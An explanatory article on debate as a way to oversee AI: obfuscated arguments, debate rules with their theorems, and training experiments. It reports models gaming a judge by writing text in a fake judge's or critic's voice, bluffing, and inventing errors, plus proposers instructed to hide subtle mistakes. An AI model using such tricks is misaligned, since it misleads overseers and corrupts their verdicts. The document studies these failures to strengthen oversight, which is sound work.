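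Asking the helpers for probabilities is better but doesn't solve the problem. If each helper is 99.9% sure that its range is empty and the overseer treats the answers as independent, the overseer will calculate about a 36% chance that all 1,024 ranges are empty. The right figure is zero, which the overseer could have found out by asking any helper to run a primality test on the whole number.

In reply to a reader, the team behind the 2020 experiments explained that an overseer can't always tell a good decomposition with a right answer from an obfuscated one with a wrong answer without unpacking the whole tree. If the model chooses the decomposition and is rewarded for the overseer's approval, it could learn to choose obfuscated ones.

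### Three replies, and how far they go

One reader proposed that the honest debater start a new debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. The team agreed that this was the obvious next step, but worried that the evidence may be hard to put into words. A physicist might say only that one way of setting up the problem feels messy and another feels clean, which gives a judge without that experience no reason to believe the physicist. The dishonest debater can also make the same accusation against an honest argument. An obfuscated argument works even if it doesn't fool the other expert, as long as that expert can't explain to the judge what is suspicious about it.

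Another suggestion was to have both debaters write out their complete arguments before the debate, in language the judge can understand, and let each quote from the other's text. The honest debater could then look for a contradiction or an unsupported statement. This works, and the team said it was close to how they imagined running debates in practice. But it limits debate to arguments short enough to write down, which is the limit that MA describes. In a software example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the debater who wrote the code would have to document how and why every piece of it works, thoroughly enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance. And if there is enough computing power to check every step, a model trained to imitate a human checker could go over both texts without a debate.

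A judge who trusts an honest debater's intuition has to trust a dishonest debater's claim to intuition as well. Yet people are often justified in being 90% confident about something without being able to write down, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check. Much of what a language model knows may be of this sort. A model that has learned to translate a language from large amounts of text, without a dictionary or translated examples, might translate a sentence correctly but have no step-by-step argument that the translation is right. Barnes and Christiano thought that debate suits knowledge gained by reasoning in steps but is poorly suited to knowledge gained by finding patterns in data. For the latter, they looked to research on making the patterns themselves trustworthy, instead of defending each answer in a debate.

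However, lying about such knowledge may not be easy. A commenter on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suspected that a false translation would soon contradict itself. The commenter also pointed out that an obfuscated argument has to spread its doubt over many steps. This is easy with prime factors but may often be hard, and it may be possible to recognise when it is. The reply was that milder cases are common. When someone asks for the best design, a debater can defend the best one it has found while suspecting that further work would turn up a better one. But an opponent with more computing time can usually expose this by finding the better design. Factoring is unusual because a long search can turn up nothing useful until it finds the answer.

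Barnes has become less certain that her recipe can produce an obfuscated argument for every claim. In 2025 she wrote that it might well fail to do so under fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is organised.

### Have trained models done this?

The published examples of obfuscated arguments in ordinary language come from the human debaters in the 2020 experiments. When a reader asked if the team had tested whether other experts could find the flaws, the answer was "not systematically". People may also be unusually bad at constructing such arguments, in which case the experiments understate what a model could do.

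In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues still cited these experiments when they wrote that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in practice and was likely to attract debaters in some settings. That is a lot to conclude from a small group of people and a handful of physics puzzles. But the experiments do show that the problem occurs outside cryptography, which weakens the main reason for thinking it might not matter.

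*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) describes a different failure in a small training experiment. Guan and Hou trained two copies of a one-billion-parameter model on questions about long passages. One copy broke claims into smaller ones, and the other estimated how likely each was to be true. They report that the agents came to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or settled into exchanges that carried no information. A model that small may not be able to build a long, coherent argument with one hidden mistake, so the result is little evidence of whether a stronger model would.

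Larger training experiments have mostly avoided the settings where the problem should be worst. Kenton and colleagues trained debaters on mathematics, where a program can check the answers, and suggested tasks without such a check for future work. In 2025, Irving said that experiments since the original write-up had been too weak in various ways to detect obfuscated arguments. Barnes blamed the way researchers usually measure success. To show that debate beats some alternative by a statistically significant margin, they need many debates, so each one has to use few resources and stay shallow, which leaves little room for a mistake that nobody can find.

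## Can new debate rules defeat arguments with hidden flaws?

Researchers have designed several sets of rules to stop a debater from winning with a mistake that nobody can find. One requires the debater to write out the whole argument so that the opponent can check every step. Another lets the opponent doubt an argument without having to say where it goes wrong. Each has a proof that honesty is rewarded under certain conditions, but also excludes some correct arguments.

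### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) requires the proposer to write out its full argument in steps that a person could judge one at a time. The critic reads all the steps and points to one it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the argument contains a false step, the critic can find it by going through the steps in order.

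Doubly-efficient debate is named for limiting the work of both the honest debater and the judge. If checking the full argument takes T steps, the honest debater needs computation on the order of T log T, which is little more than solving the problem takes. The judge makes a fixed number of judgements, however long the argument is. The honest side wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, but the proof assumes that both debaters can predict what a person would say about any step.

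People often disagree, so the debaters may have to predict what percentage of human raters would make a particular judgment. Suppose a researcher asks an AI to review the studies on whether caffeine helps students learn and leave out any with a clear methodological flaw. The proposer leaves out one study and predicts that 75% of raters would see such a flaw in it. If the critic objects, raters look at the study, and the proposer wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%.

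Raters would hardly notice if one of these predictions were off by a tenth of a percentage point, but in a review that depends on 1,000 judgements, errors of that size could together reverse the conclusion. The theorem therefore covers only procedures that tolerate small errors. If every prediction shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final answer must shift by less than Kδ, where K is a fixed number. The number of human judgements grows with K² but not with the length of the argument. Even with K = 1, the published protocol samples about 20 million human judgements, because it has to detect a prediction that is off by a sixth of a percentage point.

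These rules suit a legal contract, one of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' examples, because the whole text already exists and the critic can read every clause. They don't suit a conclusion whose full explanation would be too long to write, because doubly-efficient debate removes the option of expanding only the disputed part.

### Doubting an argument without finding the mistake

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and Irving introduced in 2025, keeps the step-by-step narrowing. The proposer becomes the prover, and an estimator replaces the critic. A debate runs as follows.

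1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives the probability that the answer is yes.
2. The prover splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for each subclaim, which may depend on whether the earlier ones are true.
4. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. The prover splits that subclaim in the same way, until a subclaim is simple enough for the judge to decide.

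The critic had to find the false subclaim under the older rules, while under the new rules the prover has to find a wrong probability and know whether it is too high or too low.

The prover can earn rewards at three points, and whatever it gains, the estimator loses. It gets a small reward at the start if the estimator agrees with its answer. After each split, a consistency check compares the estimator's probability for a claim with the probability that its numbers for the subclaims imply. At the end, the judge's verdict replaces the implied probability. If the estimator gave a claim the probability p and the result is v (1 for true, 0 for false), the prover receives

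stake × s × (v − p),

where s is +1 if the prover said "too low", −1 if it said "too high" and 0 if it said "about right". The stakes rise by the same factor from each stage to the next.

Suppose a prover claims that a program made of ten modules has no bugs. A failed run has shown both sides that exactly one module is faulty, but neither can tell which. The estimator gives the main claim a probability of 0 and each module a 90% chance of working. These probabilities are consistent, because the estimator can also give the tenth module a probability of 0 of working if the first nine work.

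The prover now has to name a wrong number. If it picks the fourth module and says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 when the module works and loses 0.9 when it doesn't. With a final stake of 1, that comes to

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

on average. Saying "too high" also earns nothing on average. The main claim remains unsupported, and the prover has missed the small starting reward, which it would have received for admitting that the program has a bug.

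Splitting the argument into more modules doesn't help the prover. With 1,000 modules, the estimator assigns each a 99.9% probability of being correct, and the average gain is still zero. Under the older rules, a critic who had to guess the faulty module would have lost 999 out of 1,000 debates.

Now suppose that all ten modules work, but the estimator gives the same doubtful answers. The prover can pick any module and say "too low", and the judge will confirm it every time. If the estimator avoids this by raising its probability for each module to 100%, this implies that the whole program works, which contradicts its earlier 0%. The table shows the prover's average rewards when it claims that the program has no bugs. The stakes are 0.01 at the start, 0.1 for consistency and 1 for the judge's check.

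| Program | Estimator's probabilities | Start | Consistency | Judge's check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fault nobody can find | 0% overall, 90% per module | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No faults | 100% overall, 100% per module | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| No faults | 0% overall, 90% per module | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| No faults | 0% overall, 100% per module | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

An estimator facing a sound argument therefore loses least by admitting that it is sound.

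All this depends on the estimator being about as good as the prover at spotting faults. Suppose the prover planted the faulty module, and the estimator still estimates 90%. The prover can pick that module, say "too high" and gain 0.9, far more than it could get by answering honestly. With a weak estimator, the rules would reward a prover for planting faults and then exposing them.

### What the theorems guarantee

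Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove one result about honest provers and one about dishonest ones. The first needs a condition called stability, which limits how much a claim can depend on small errors in its subclaims. Let z* be the correct answers to the subclaims, and let M be the agreed rule for combining answers, such as "all ten must be true". A split is ρ-stable if, for every way of assigning probabilities to the possible sets of answers z in which each single answer is wrong with a probability of at most ε,

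P(M(z) ≠ M(z*)) ≤ ρε.

The ten-module argument has a ρ of 10, because a 10% doubt about each module can add up to certainty that one of them is faulty.

*Completeness* means that an honest prover with a good argument can win. If the prover knows the answers to all the subclaims and every split is ρ-stable, then over d rounds of splitting it can secure an average reward of at least

1/ρᵈ⁺¹,

whatever the estimator does. In the example, d is 1 and ρ is 10, which gives the 0.01 in the table.

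*Soundness* means that lying doesn't pay. For every strategy the prover might adopt, there is an estimator that holds its average reward to at most

c/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η,

where c is the share of questions that the prover answers correctly, and η is a margin that the estimator can shrink by using more computation. Soundness does not require stability. A prover may split a claim into as many fragile and unanswerable pieces as it likes, and some estimator can still deny it a profit.

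That estimator may be hard to obtain. The proof constructs it with online gradient descent, correcting the estimator's probabilities wherever the prover could tell them apart from the truth. Nobody could run this procedure, because each correction uses the true answers. The proof shows that a good estimator of limited size exists, but training would have to find one in some other way. The estimator's size also grows at least as fast as 2²𐞥, where q is the number of subclaims in a split, so ten subclaims multiply it by about a million.

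The reward for honesty can also be too small to notice. After four rounds of splitting with a ρ of 10, a prover that always tells the truth earns only 0.00001 more on average than one that always lies, while a single verdict from the judge can change the reward by almost 1. With a ρ of 4, the honest prover's average advantage is about 0.001.

The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so a prover could still get away with lying on a few. It assumes that the estimator adapts fully to each strategy the prover uses, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for every update to the prover.

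### The error in the first version

The main theorem in the first preprint was wrong because of how the paper defined stability. Chen, Li and Xun, who later joined as co-authors, found the error, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026. The original definition limited changes in each subclaim's conditional probability given the answers to earlier subclaims, while the corrected one limits changes in each subclaim's overall probability.

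For example, suppose a claim is true if most of 99 subclaims are true, and all of them are. If an estimator gives each subclaim an independent 5% chance of being false, the majority almost never changes, so the argument looks extremely stable. But the estimator could instead give a 5% chance that all 99 are false together. Each subclaim still has a 95% chance of being true, so the prover can gain no more by challenging any one of them, yet the main claim now has a 5% chance of being false. The original definition did not cover this second estimator, because the estimator's conditional probabilities are far from the truth. If one subclaim turns out to be false, it expects all the others to be false too.

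The original theorem required a ρ of 1/2, which would mean that an error at least halves as it passes from the subclaims to the claim. Under the corrected definition, ρ is never below 1 for a claim that depends on its subclaims, so an error cannot shrink. The soundness result still holds, but honest provers have a harder task than the first version suggested.

Before the correction, Barnes had commented on the post by Brown-Cohen and Irving. She praised the formal work but did not think it should change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She also found the paper's title a bit misleading because of its claim to avoid obfuscation.

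### True arguments that lose

The rules reject a true claim if every argument the prover can find for it is fragile. The clearest case is a long argument in which every step is necessary, as in many mathematical proofs. Suppose a sound argument has 1,000 necessary steps and the stakes are those in the table. An estimator can assign a probability of 0% to the conclusion and 99.9% to each step. The prover then gains only 0.001 by challenging a step, less than the 0.01 it would gain if the estimator were honest, so the estimator benefits from doubting a sound argument. Lowering the starting stake to 0.000001 would remove this incentive but leave almost no reward for honesty.

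Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this loss for the sake of safety, because the protocol can't distinguish true arguments of this kind from false ones. They also consider it reasonable to distrust an argument that would fail if one imprecise human judgement were slightly off. Scientists who combine many studies do something similar when they leave out one study at a time to see whether the conclusion changes.

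A prover needs only one stable argument, and training should push it to find one. To argue that a program works, it might supply many overlapping tests, so that the conclusion is probably right even if some tests are poor evidence. The judge then has to decide whether the pieces of evidence are independent. If ten tests are based on the same mistaken idea of what the program should do, passing all ten proves little more than passing one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how a judge could establish independence in general.

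### Could better rules rescue fragile arguments?

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. The prover splits its claim into subclaims and states an answer to each. If the opponent shows that the split is too fragile, the prover loses at once. Otherwise, the opponent picks a subclaim at random and the debate continues there. The opponent has to understand how the claim depends on its subclaims, but doesn't need any idea which are false.

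The random choice favours subclaims that matter more. The opponent weights the subclaims so that any group large enough to overturn the claim has a total weight of at least 1, while keeping the sum of all the weights as small as possible. That sum is ρ, the same number as in the stability condition. If the claim is false, picking a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight gives at least a 1 in ρ chance of picking a false one.

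In their example of a claim that rests on a majority of 99 papers, ρ falls quickly as the evidence gets stronger.

| Papers said to support the claim | False ones needed to overturn it | ρ | Chance that one random pick finds a false one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | 26% |
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | 51% |

Over d rounds, the opponent catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. If every split in a four-round debate looks like the middle row, that minimum is about 1 in 227, and roughly 1,000 repetitions would catch the false claim 99% of the time. By comparison, the full tree has 99⁴ endpoints, or about 96 million. The protocol also removes two weaknesses of prover-estimator debate, since its guarantee holds for each individual question and honesty is the best strategy whatever the other side does. Splits into 99 subclaims are no longer a problem either, because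 the opponent doesn't have to construct a probability distribution.

But fragile arguments still lose, and Li and colleagues show that cleverer rules of this kind can't save them. Any procedure that gets the answer right with a probability of at least 1 − e, for an e below one half, has to make at least

(1 − 2e)ρᵈ

queries to human judgement, counting the opponent's predictions of human verdicts as well as the judge's own verdicts. For a four-round argument in which each claim needs all ten of its subclaims, that is about as many queries as there are endpoints, so the procedure has to check nearly everything. Doubly-efficient debate doesn't escape this bound. It spares the judge, but the critic still has to go through the whole argument.

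The bound assumes that the protocol can use human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers. A protocol designed with more knowledge of how people reach their verdicts might do better. Li and colleagues doubt, though, that anyone could adapt the known mathematical methods, because these need something like the source code of human judgement. They also suggest looking for ways to exploit the prover's own limits, such as its inability to find the flaw in its argument.

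### The first training test

Guan and Hou's small experiment was the first attempt to train language models with prover-estimator debate. Both players started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and the questions were about passages from QuALITY. Because people can easily answer such questions after reading the passage, Guan and Hou used larger models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, as the final judge.

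Training ran for up to 100 iterations. In each one, the estimator learned to bring its probabilities closer to the judge's verdicts. Every fifth iteration, the prover also trained on its rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

Neither player clearly improved. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its errors varied widely between iterations. The prover's average reward was mostly below zero, and its behaviour barely changed from the original model's. Runs with 3-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models gave similar results. In a sample debate from the 3-billion run, the prover's subclaims were barely related to the claims they were supposed to support. The estimator put every probability near 50%, even though it had access to the passage.

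These measurements only partly support the paper's claim that the agents settled on degenerate strategies. The exchanges carried little information, but the prover barely changed, so it did not learn to exploit the estimator. Guan and Hou compare it to a fixed model that sometimes wins by chance. Their explanation is that incoherent subclaims made the judge's verdicts unreliable, the estimator could not learn from those verdicts, and the prover's rewards then had little to do with the quality of its arguments.

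They conclude that the failure is structural and not just a matter of scale, because incentives that are good in theory do not necessarily produce rewards a model can learn from. This worry is fair because the theoretical reward for honesty can be small. But the prover received at most 20 updates in the main run, and that alone may explain why it hardly changed.

The set-up also differed from the theory in important ways. In the theory, the estimator loses whatever the prover gains. Guan and Hou instead trained it on the judge's labels for individual subclaims. Those labels would not exist in the cases debate is meant for, where only the last subclaim is simple enough to judge. To reflect the stability condition, they had the judge check each final claim several times and took a majority vote. This makes a single verdict more reliable, but it doesn't help an argument survive a false subclaim.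 The debates were also shallow, and none contained a deliberately hidden flaw.

The experiment is therefore evidence that small models are hard to train this way, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the rules stop obfuscated arguments. To study that question, Guan and Hou plan to first confirm that the judge gives consistent verdicts, then train the estimator by itself on a fixed set of coherent subclaims. They would test deep arguments with hidden flaws only once joint training is stable.

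## Does a trained opponent stop an AI from fooling the judge?

Guan and Hou's models were too small to show what happens when a capable debater trains against a judge for a long time. Most earlier experiments used debaters whose training had ended and measured how often the judge picked the right answer. In August 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind reported a much larger training experiment. A model that trained against a judge alone soon learned to fool it, while a model that also faced a trained critic kept solving problems correctly. The critic had this effect only after the researchers limited how much it could write.

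### What the earlier experiments measured

Michael and colleagues used people as debaters in 2023, most of them from New York University's debate team. The debaters had read a science-fiction story, and each argued for one of two answers to a question about it. The judge hadn't read the story and saw only the arguments and short quotations that software had verified. Judges picked the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. When GPT-4 replaced the people making the arguments, debate lost its advantage, partly because GPT-4 was bad at lying. Judges picked the right answer 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong one, but 60% of the time when a human consultant did.

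Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of question in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* to study what happens when models become more persuasive. They used best-of-N to pick the most persuasive of up to 16 versions of each argument. This made judges more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy. Debaters had improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones. They capped each transcript at 900 words because AI judges tend to favour whoever writes more. They also warned that their results depended on verified quotations, because without them a debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer was right.

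In 2024, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues compared debate with consultancy on nine tasks, including mathematics and logic problems on which the judge had the same information as the debaters. Judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy on all nine. But on the problems without hidden information, they did little or no better after a debate than when they answered alone. Picking the best of four arguments made debaters more persuasive without making judges noticeably more accurate, which the researchers considered a mildly bad sign for debate training.

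In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained their debaters with a variant of direct preference optimisation rather than ordinary reinforcement learning. The model writes two speeches for the same side, and training raises the probability of the one the judge finds more convincing. After two rounds of this, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters won 67% of its debates against other versions of itself, compared with 31% for the version before these rounds. Judges were 4 percentage points more accurate with the trained debaters. Radhakrishnan's 2023 attempt, which used reinforcement learning, had not found a significant improvement.

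Arnesen and colleagues also trained consultants, who then persuaded the judge more often (50% of the time, up from 36%) but didn't make its verdicts more accurate. The trained debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story as before, while the consultants mostly repeated themselves. A second judge model, not used in the training, largely agreed with the first about which debaters were most convincing (a correlation of 0.98). It agreed much less about the consultants (0.51), apparently because they had learned what worked on the first judge.

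| Who argued and who judged | Right verdicts in consultancy | Right verdicts in debate |
|---|---|---|
| People argued, people judged (2023) | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 argued, people judged (2023) | 80% | 78% |
| Models argued, people judged (2024) | 78% | 88% |
| Models argued, a model judged (2024) | 54% | 76% |
| Models trained on debates or consultancies argued, a model judged (2024) | 68% | 77% |

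When Arnesen and colleagues showed the judge side-by-side speeches by two consultants who hadn't seen each other's, the judge was right 75% of the time. Most of the benefit therefore came from hearing both sides, and rebuttals added at most two points, so the last row doesn't show that the debaters were good at catching each other's mistakes. This is a problem for the original case for debate, which relied on an opponent who exposes lies.

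These percentages don't predict what long training would do, because training changes the debaters and favours whatever fools the judge. Michael and colleagues acknowledged that a dishonest strategy might exist that their human debaters had missed, and that finding it would take much stronger optimisation. The experiments also assigned each debater an answer, so even the trained debaters were learning to argue for answers they had not chosen, whereas debate training is supposed to improve the answers themselves.

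### How the DeepMind experiment worked

Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stayed fixed during training. Working alone, the judge solved about 67% of the problems set aside for testing. The model being trained started slightly below that level but soon passed it.

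They compared three kinds of training:

- In single-agent training, a proposer wrote a solution, and the judge decided whether its final answer was right.
- In debate training, a critic read the solution and wrote a short critique before the judge decided.
- In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program compared the final answer with the known one. This gives a rough upper limit on what the other two could achieve.

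The first two kinds of training made no use of the known answers, which the researchers needed only to measure what was happening.

The judge voted eight times on each solution, and in debate training the two players split the reward according to those votes. Both players could reason privately at any length before writing the part that the judge saw. They were the same model with different instructions, so each round of training changed both. To train a turn, the system generated the earlier turns once, then generated several versions of that turn and updated the model using their rewards. About half of the training taught the model to solve problems and half taught it to criticise. The researchers had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep two-player training stable, so debate took longer to reach its best accuracy.

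### Measuring whether the judge still works

A rising reward may mean that the solutions are getting better or that the judge is accepting more bad ones. To tell these apart, Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). It compares the judge's verdicts with the known answers and runs from 1, when every verdict is right, to −1, when every verdict is wrong. Verdicts that have nothing to do with correctness score about 0. The formula is

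MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)),

where TP is the number of correct solutions that the judge accepts, TN the number of wrong ones it rejects, FP the number of wrong ones it accepts and FN the number of correct ones it rejects.

Suppose the judge reviews 100 solutions early in training and another 100 later, with these invented results:

| | Early | Later |
|---|---|---|
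| Correct solutions accepted (TP) | 63 | 64 |
| Correct solutions rejected (FN) | 7 | 1 |
| Wrong solutions accepted (FP) | 6 | 28 |
| Wrong solutions rejected (TN) | 24 | 7 |
| Share of all solutions accepted | 69% | 92% |

The early MCC is

(63 × 24 − 6 × 7) / √(69 × 70 × 30 × 31) ≈ 0.69,

and the later one is

(64 × 7 − 28 × 1) / √(92 × 65 × 35 × 8) ≈ 0.32.

The judge now accepts 92% of solutions, up from 69%, but the number of correct solutions has dropped from 70 to 65. The judge accepts four in five wrong solutions, up from one in five. A developer who saw only the rewards would think that training was going very well, because the rewards reflect only how often the judge accepts a solution.

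The judge's plain accuracy also falls in this example, from 87% to 71%, but accuracy can be misleading. A judge that accepted all 100 of the later solutions would still be right 65% of the time, even though its verdicts would contain no information. Its MCC would be 0 (by convention, because the formula would divide by zero).

MCC also falls in the opposite failure, when a critic persuades the judge to reject correct solutions. If the judge rejected all 30 wrong solutions from the early batch but also half of the 70 correct ones, its MCC would be 0.48. Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking in their experiment as a fall in MCC during training, whichever player causes it.

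### What the model learned without a critic

In single-agent training, the reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell steadily. The proposer's accuracy rose at first and then declined, as the model went from learning mathematics to learning how to fool the judge.

The proposer's most striking trick was to write parts of its solution in the voice of a judge, or of a critic who had found nothing wrong. About 90% of its solutions contained such text by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The proposer also adopted a more authoritative tone, relied on unjustified mathematical shortcuts, and sometimes claimed that the problem was flawed. Over the same period, the judge's reviews shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The judge had not changed, so changes in the solutions must have made its reviews shorter.

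One published example is a puzzle about a secretary. During the day, the boss puts nine numbered letters on a pile, one at a time and in order, and the secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. At lunch, a colleague hears that letter 8 has been typed. In how many orders might the secretary type the remaining letters after lunch?

The proposer noted that any selection of letters 1 to 7 might still be on the pile. It then assumed that letter 9 would arrive next and that the secretary would type it first, which gave 2⁷ = 128 orders. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive at any point while the secretary types the others. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possibilities, and summing over all selections gives 704.

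After its solution, the proposer added a long commentary in which an imaginary critic checked each step and concluded that "Bob can't find flaws". (Bob is the researchers' name for the critic, but this kind of training had no critic.) An imaginary judge then praised the logic, and the text ended with several remarks about being rewarded. The real judge accepted the answer. Its review followed the proposer's argument step by step. It stated that the secretary would type letter 9 last but missed that the proposer had put it first.

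Tricks like these work on almost any problem, which may explain why the gap in reward between training problems and new ones was large with RLVR but far smaller when a judge gave the rewards. The gap also widened less with a judge than with RLVR when the researchers trained on only a fifth of the problems. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same from one problem to the next, while mathematical skills are more specific, but they are still investigating the cause. If they are right, a model could learn a trick from a few problems where it works and then use it everywhere.

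### What changed with a critic

When training included a critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer. The proposer's accuracy rose to a slightly higher peak and then stayed there.

| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 72.6% | Accuracy declines |
| Debate | 74.7% | Accuracy holds |
| RLVR | 77.3% | Accuracy holds |

At their peaks, debate closed about 45% of the gap between single-agent training and RLVR:

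(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45.

The two-point gain is small, and the evidence for it is limited. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they admit that this is overconfident. The calculation treats the model's multiple solutions to the same problem as independent, although they tend to succeed or fail together. The comparison also rests on only three single-agent runs, four debate runs and one RLVR run. The debate runs differed in their word limits or instructions but produced similar results.

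The behaviour after the peak matters more, because a developer without the known answers can't tell when to stop and would probably train a single agent well past its peak. With debate, stopping late would have done little harm.

With a critic present, the proposer no longer wrote in the judge's voice, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. The judge went back to checking solutions step by step. Kenton and colleagues don't know exactly how the critic caused this. They suspect that accuracy peaked higher because the judge stayed reliable for longer, which gave the model more time to learn mathematics before persuasion became the easier way to get reward.

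At its best, the critic helped the judge catch a subtle error. In one problem, two quantities E and F, built from ratios of three positive numbers, add up to 8, and the task is to minimize the product EF. The proposer worked out that E couldn't be less than about 3.62 and used that value to get a product of 15.86. In fewer than 100 words, the critic objected that no three positive numbers give this value of E. The judge checked the algebra, agreed, and rejected the solution. The true minimum is about 15.97, so the proposer's answer was off by less than 1%, and a judge who checked only whether it looked plausible would have accepted it.

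To find out whether both players were still learning, the researchers also matched proposers from some stages of training against critics from slightly earlier or later stages. Later proposers did better against the same critic until about 40% of the way through training, and later critics did better against the same proposer until about 25%. After that, neither improved consistently. The researchers saw no clear sign of the players returning to strategies they had abandoned. Barnes and colleagues had worried about this kind of instability in debates with cross-examination, which this experiment did not use.

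### A weaker judge and a longer debate

To help people supervise much stronger models, debate has to work when the judge can't solve the problem alone. Kenton and colleagues therefore weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than fifty words, which left it little room to do mathematics.

Without a critic, the proposer learned to fool the weak judge very quickly, with lines such as "The judge is convinced". A critic helped, and the judge did better still when the proposer could reply to the critique. With the reply, the proposer became nearly as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and no reply. The weak judge's MCC was lower from the start but fell at about the same rate as the normal judge's. Kenton and colleagues take this as a hint that how fast a judge deteriorates matters more than how good it is at first, although a bad judge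 slows learning.

In preliminary tests, the reply made no difference with the normal judge, presumably because one critique was enough to keep its verdicts stable. This fits the theory of debate, in which extra turns are meant to help a judge who can't settle the matter alone.

The debates were less encouraging. Against the weak judge, the critic mostly bluffed. It made up quotations from the solution, falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, and put its accusations in bold and capital letters. Its valid objections were mostly about copying errors. The proposer answered in the same style, with capitals and accusations. But the weak judge paid more attention to the mathematics after reading both sides than after reading only the critique. In one example, the proposer had solved a problem correctly, and the critic could only urge the judge to look carefully at a derivative.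 The proposer replied that the derivative was standard and correct, and the judge accepted the solution in a few sentences.

### Players with instructions to mislead

The researchers had not told the players to be dishonest in the earlier tests. In a further test, they told the proposer to solve each problem privately, then hide a subtle mistake in the solution so that the final answer would be wrong. In some runs with the weak judge, they also told the critic to push the judge towards the wrong verdict, whether or not the solution was correct.

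At first, the proposer did as it was told, though often clumsily. It jumped to answers that its own working didn't support, and sometimes gave itself away in the text for the judge, once by writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". One problem was to find the smallest number whose square root, cube root and so on up to the eighth root, all rounded down, differ from one another and from the number itself. The proposer went through five cases, showed that its method failed in every one, and then answered 1,024 anyway. The judge almost accepted this after making an arithmetic mistake and asserting that 1,024 was the known answer, but rejected it when a second check showed that the seventh and eighth roots both round down to 2.

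As training went on, the proposer stopped following the instruction and solved the problems properly. It was rewarded for answers the judge accepted, and solving a problem was evidently easier than hiding a mistake. In most comparisons, it eventually reached about the same peak accuracy as a proposer with normal instructions. A critic again kept the normal judge more reliable and raised peak accuracy compared with single-agent training.

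The dishonest critic, by contrast, kept inventing arithmetic errors throughout training. The weak judge often accepted them, which lowered its MCC, but the proposer's peak accuracy was still roughly the same. The critic may have stayed dishonest partly because only half of its instruction conflicted with its reward. The reward discouraged it from defending wrong solutions but encouraged it to attack correct ones.

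Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test. Training can easily override an instruction in a prompt, but deception learned during earlier training might be much more persistent. The result is good evidence that the reward had more influence than the prompt, but weak evidence about models that hide errors without being instructed to.

### What failed to protect the judge

Adding a critic costs time and computing power, so the researchers also tried some simpler remedies.

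In one experiment, the judge saw two solutions to the same problem and had to pick the better one. The researchers hoped that a correct solution would expose the faults of a wrong one. Instead, the model learned to fool the judge faster than in ordinary single-agent training, because the judge often preferred a solution for reasons other than correctness. This test was preliminary and did not include a separate set of new problems. In another experiment, the proposer had to present its work in short numbered steps so that the judge could check them one at a time. Accuracy peaked lower and then dropped quickly, perhaps because the model put effort into the format that it would otherwise have put into the mathematics.

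Some versions of debate failed too. When the researchers allowed draws or used a ready-made critic that didn't learn, training did no better than with a single agent, and sometimes worse. The failure with the ready-made critic suggests that the critic has to train alongside the proposer. Otherwise the proposer can keep looking for mistakes that the critic doesn't catch, as it can with a fixed judge. In a post about the study, the researchers say they suspect that strong enough training will exploit any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something in the training prevents it.

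Another set of experiments tested how good a critic could become if it trained on the known answers, with a fixed model writing the solutions. The critic learned to say whether a solution was correct reasonably well, but it improved only slowly when it had to persuade the judge of the correct verdict. The judge's verdicts may have been too hard to change, or its votes may have been too erratic for the critic to learn from.

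### Keeping the critic in check

That difficulty gives the critic an incentive to find easier ways to win. The judge tended to favor whichever debater wrote more. In early runs without a word limit, the critic's critiques grew longer and longer, and it was soon winning almost every debate while the proposer's accuracy collapsed.

A dominant critic ruins training by removing the difference in reward between correct and wrong solutions. Suppose correct solutions earn an average reward of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.3. If the critic's bluffs lower both by 0.2, correct solutions still earn 0.5 more, so the proposer has as much reason as before to get the answer right. But if the critic wins every debate, both earn nothing, and the proposer can't learn from its rewards.

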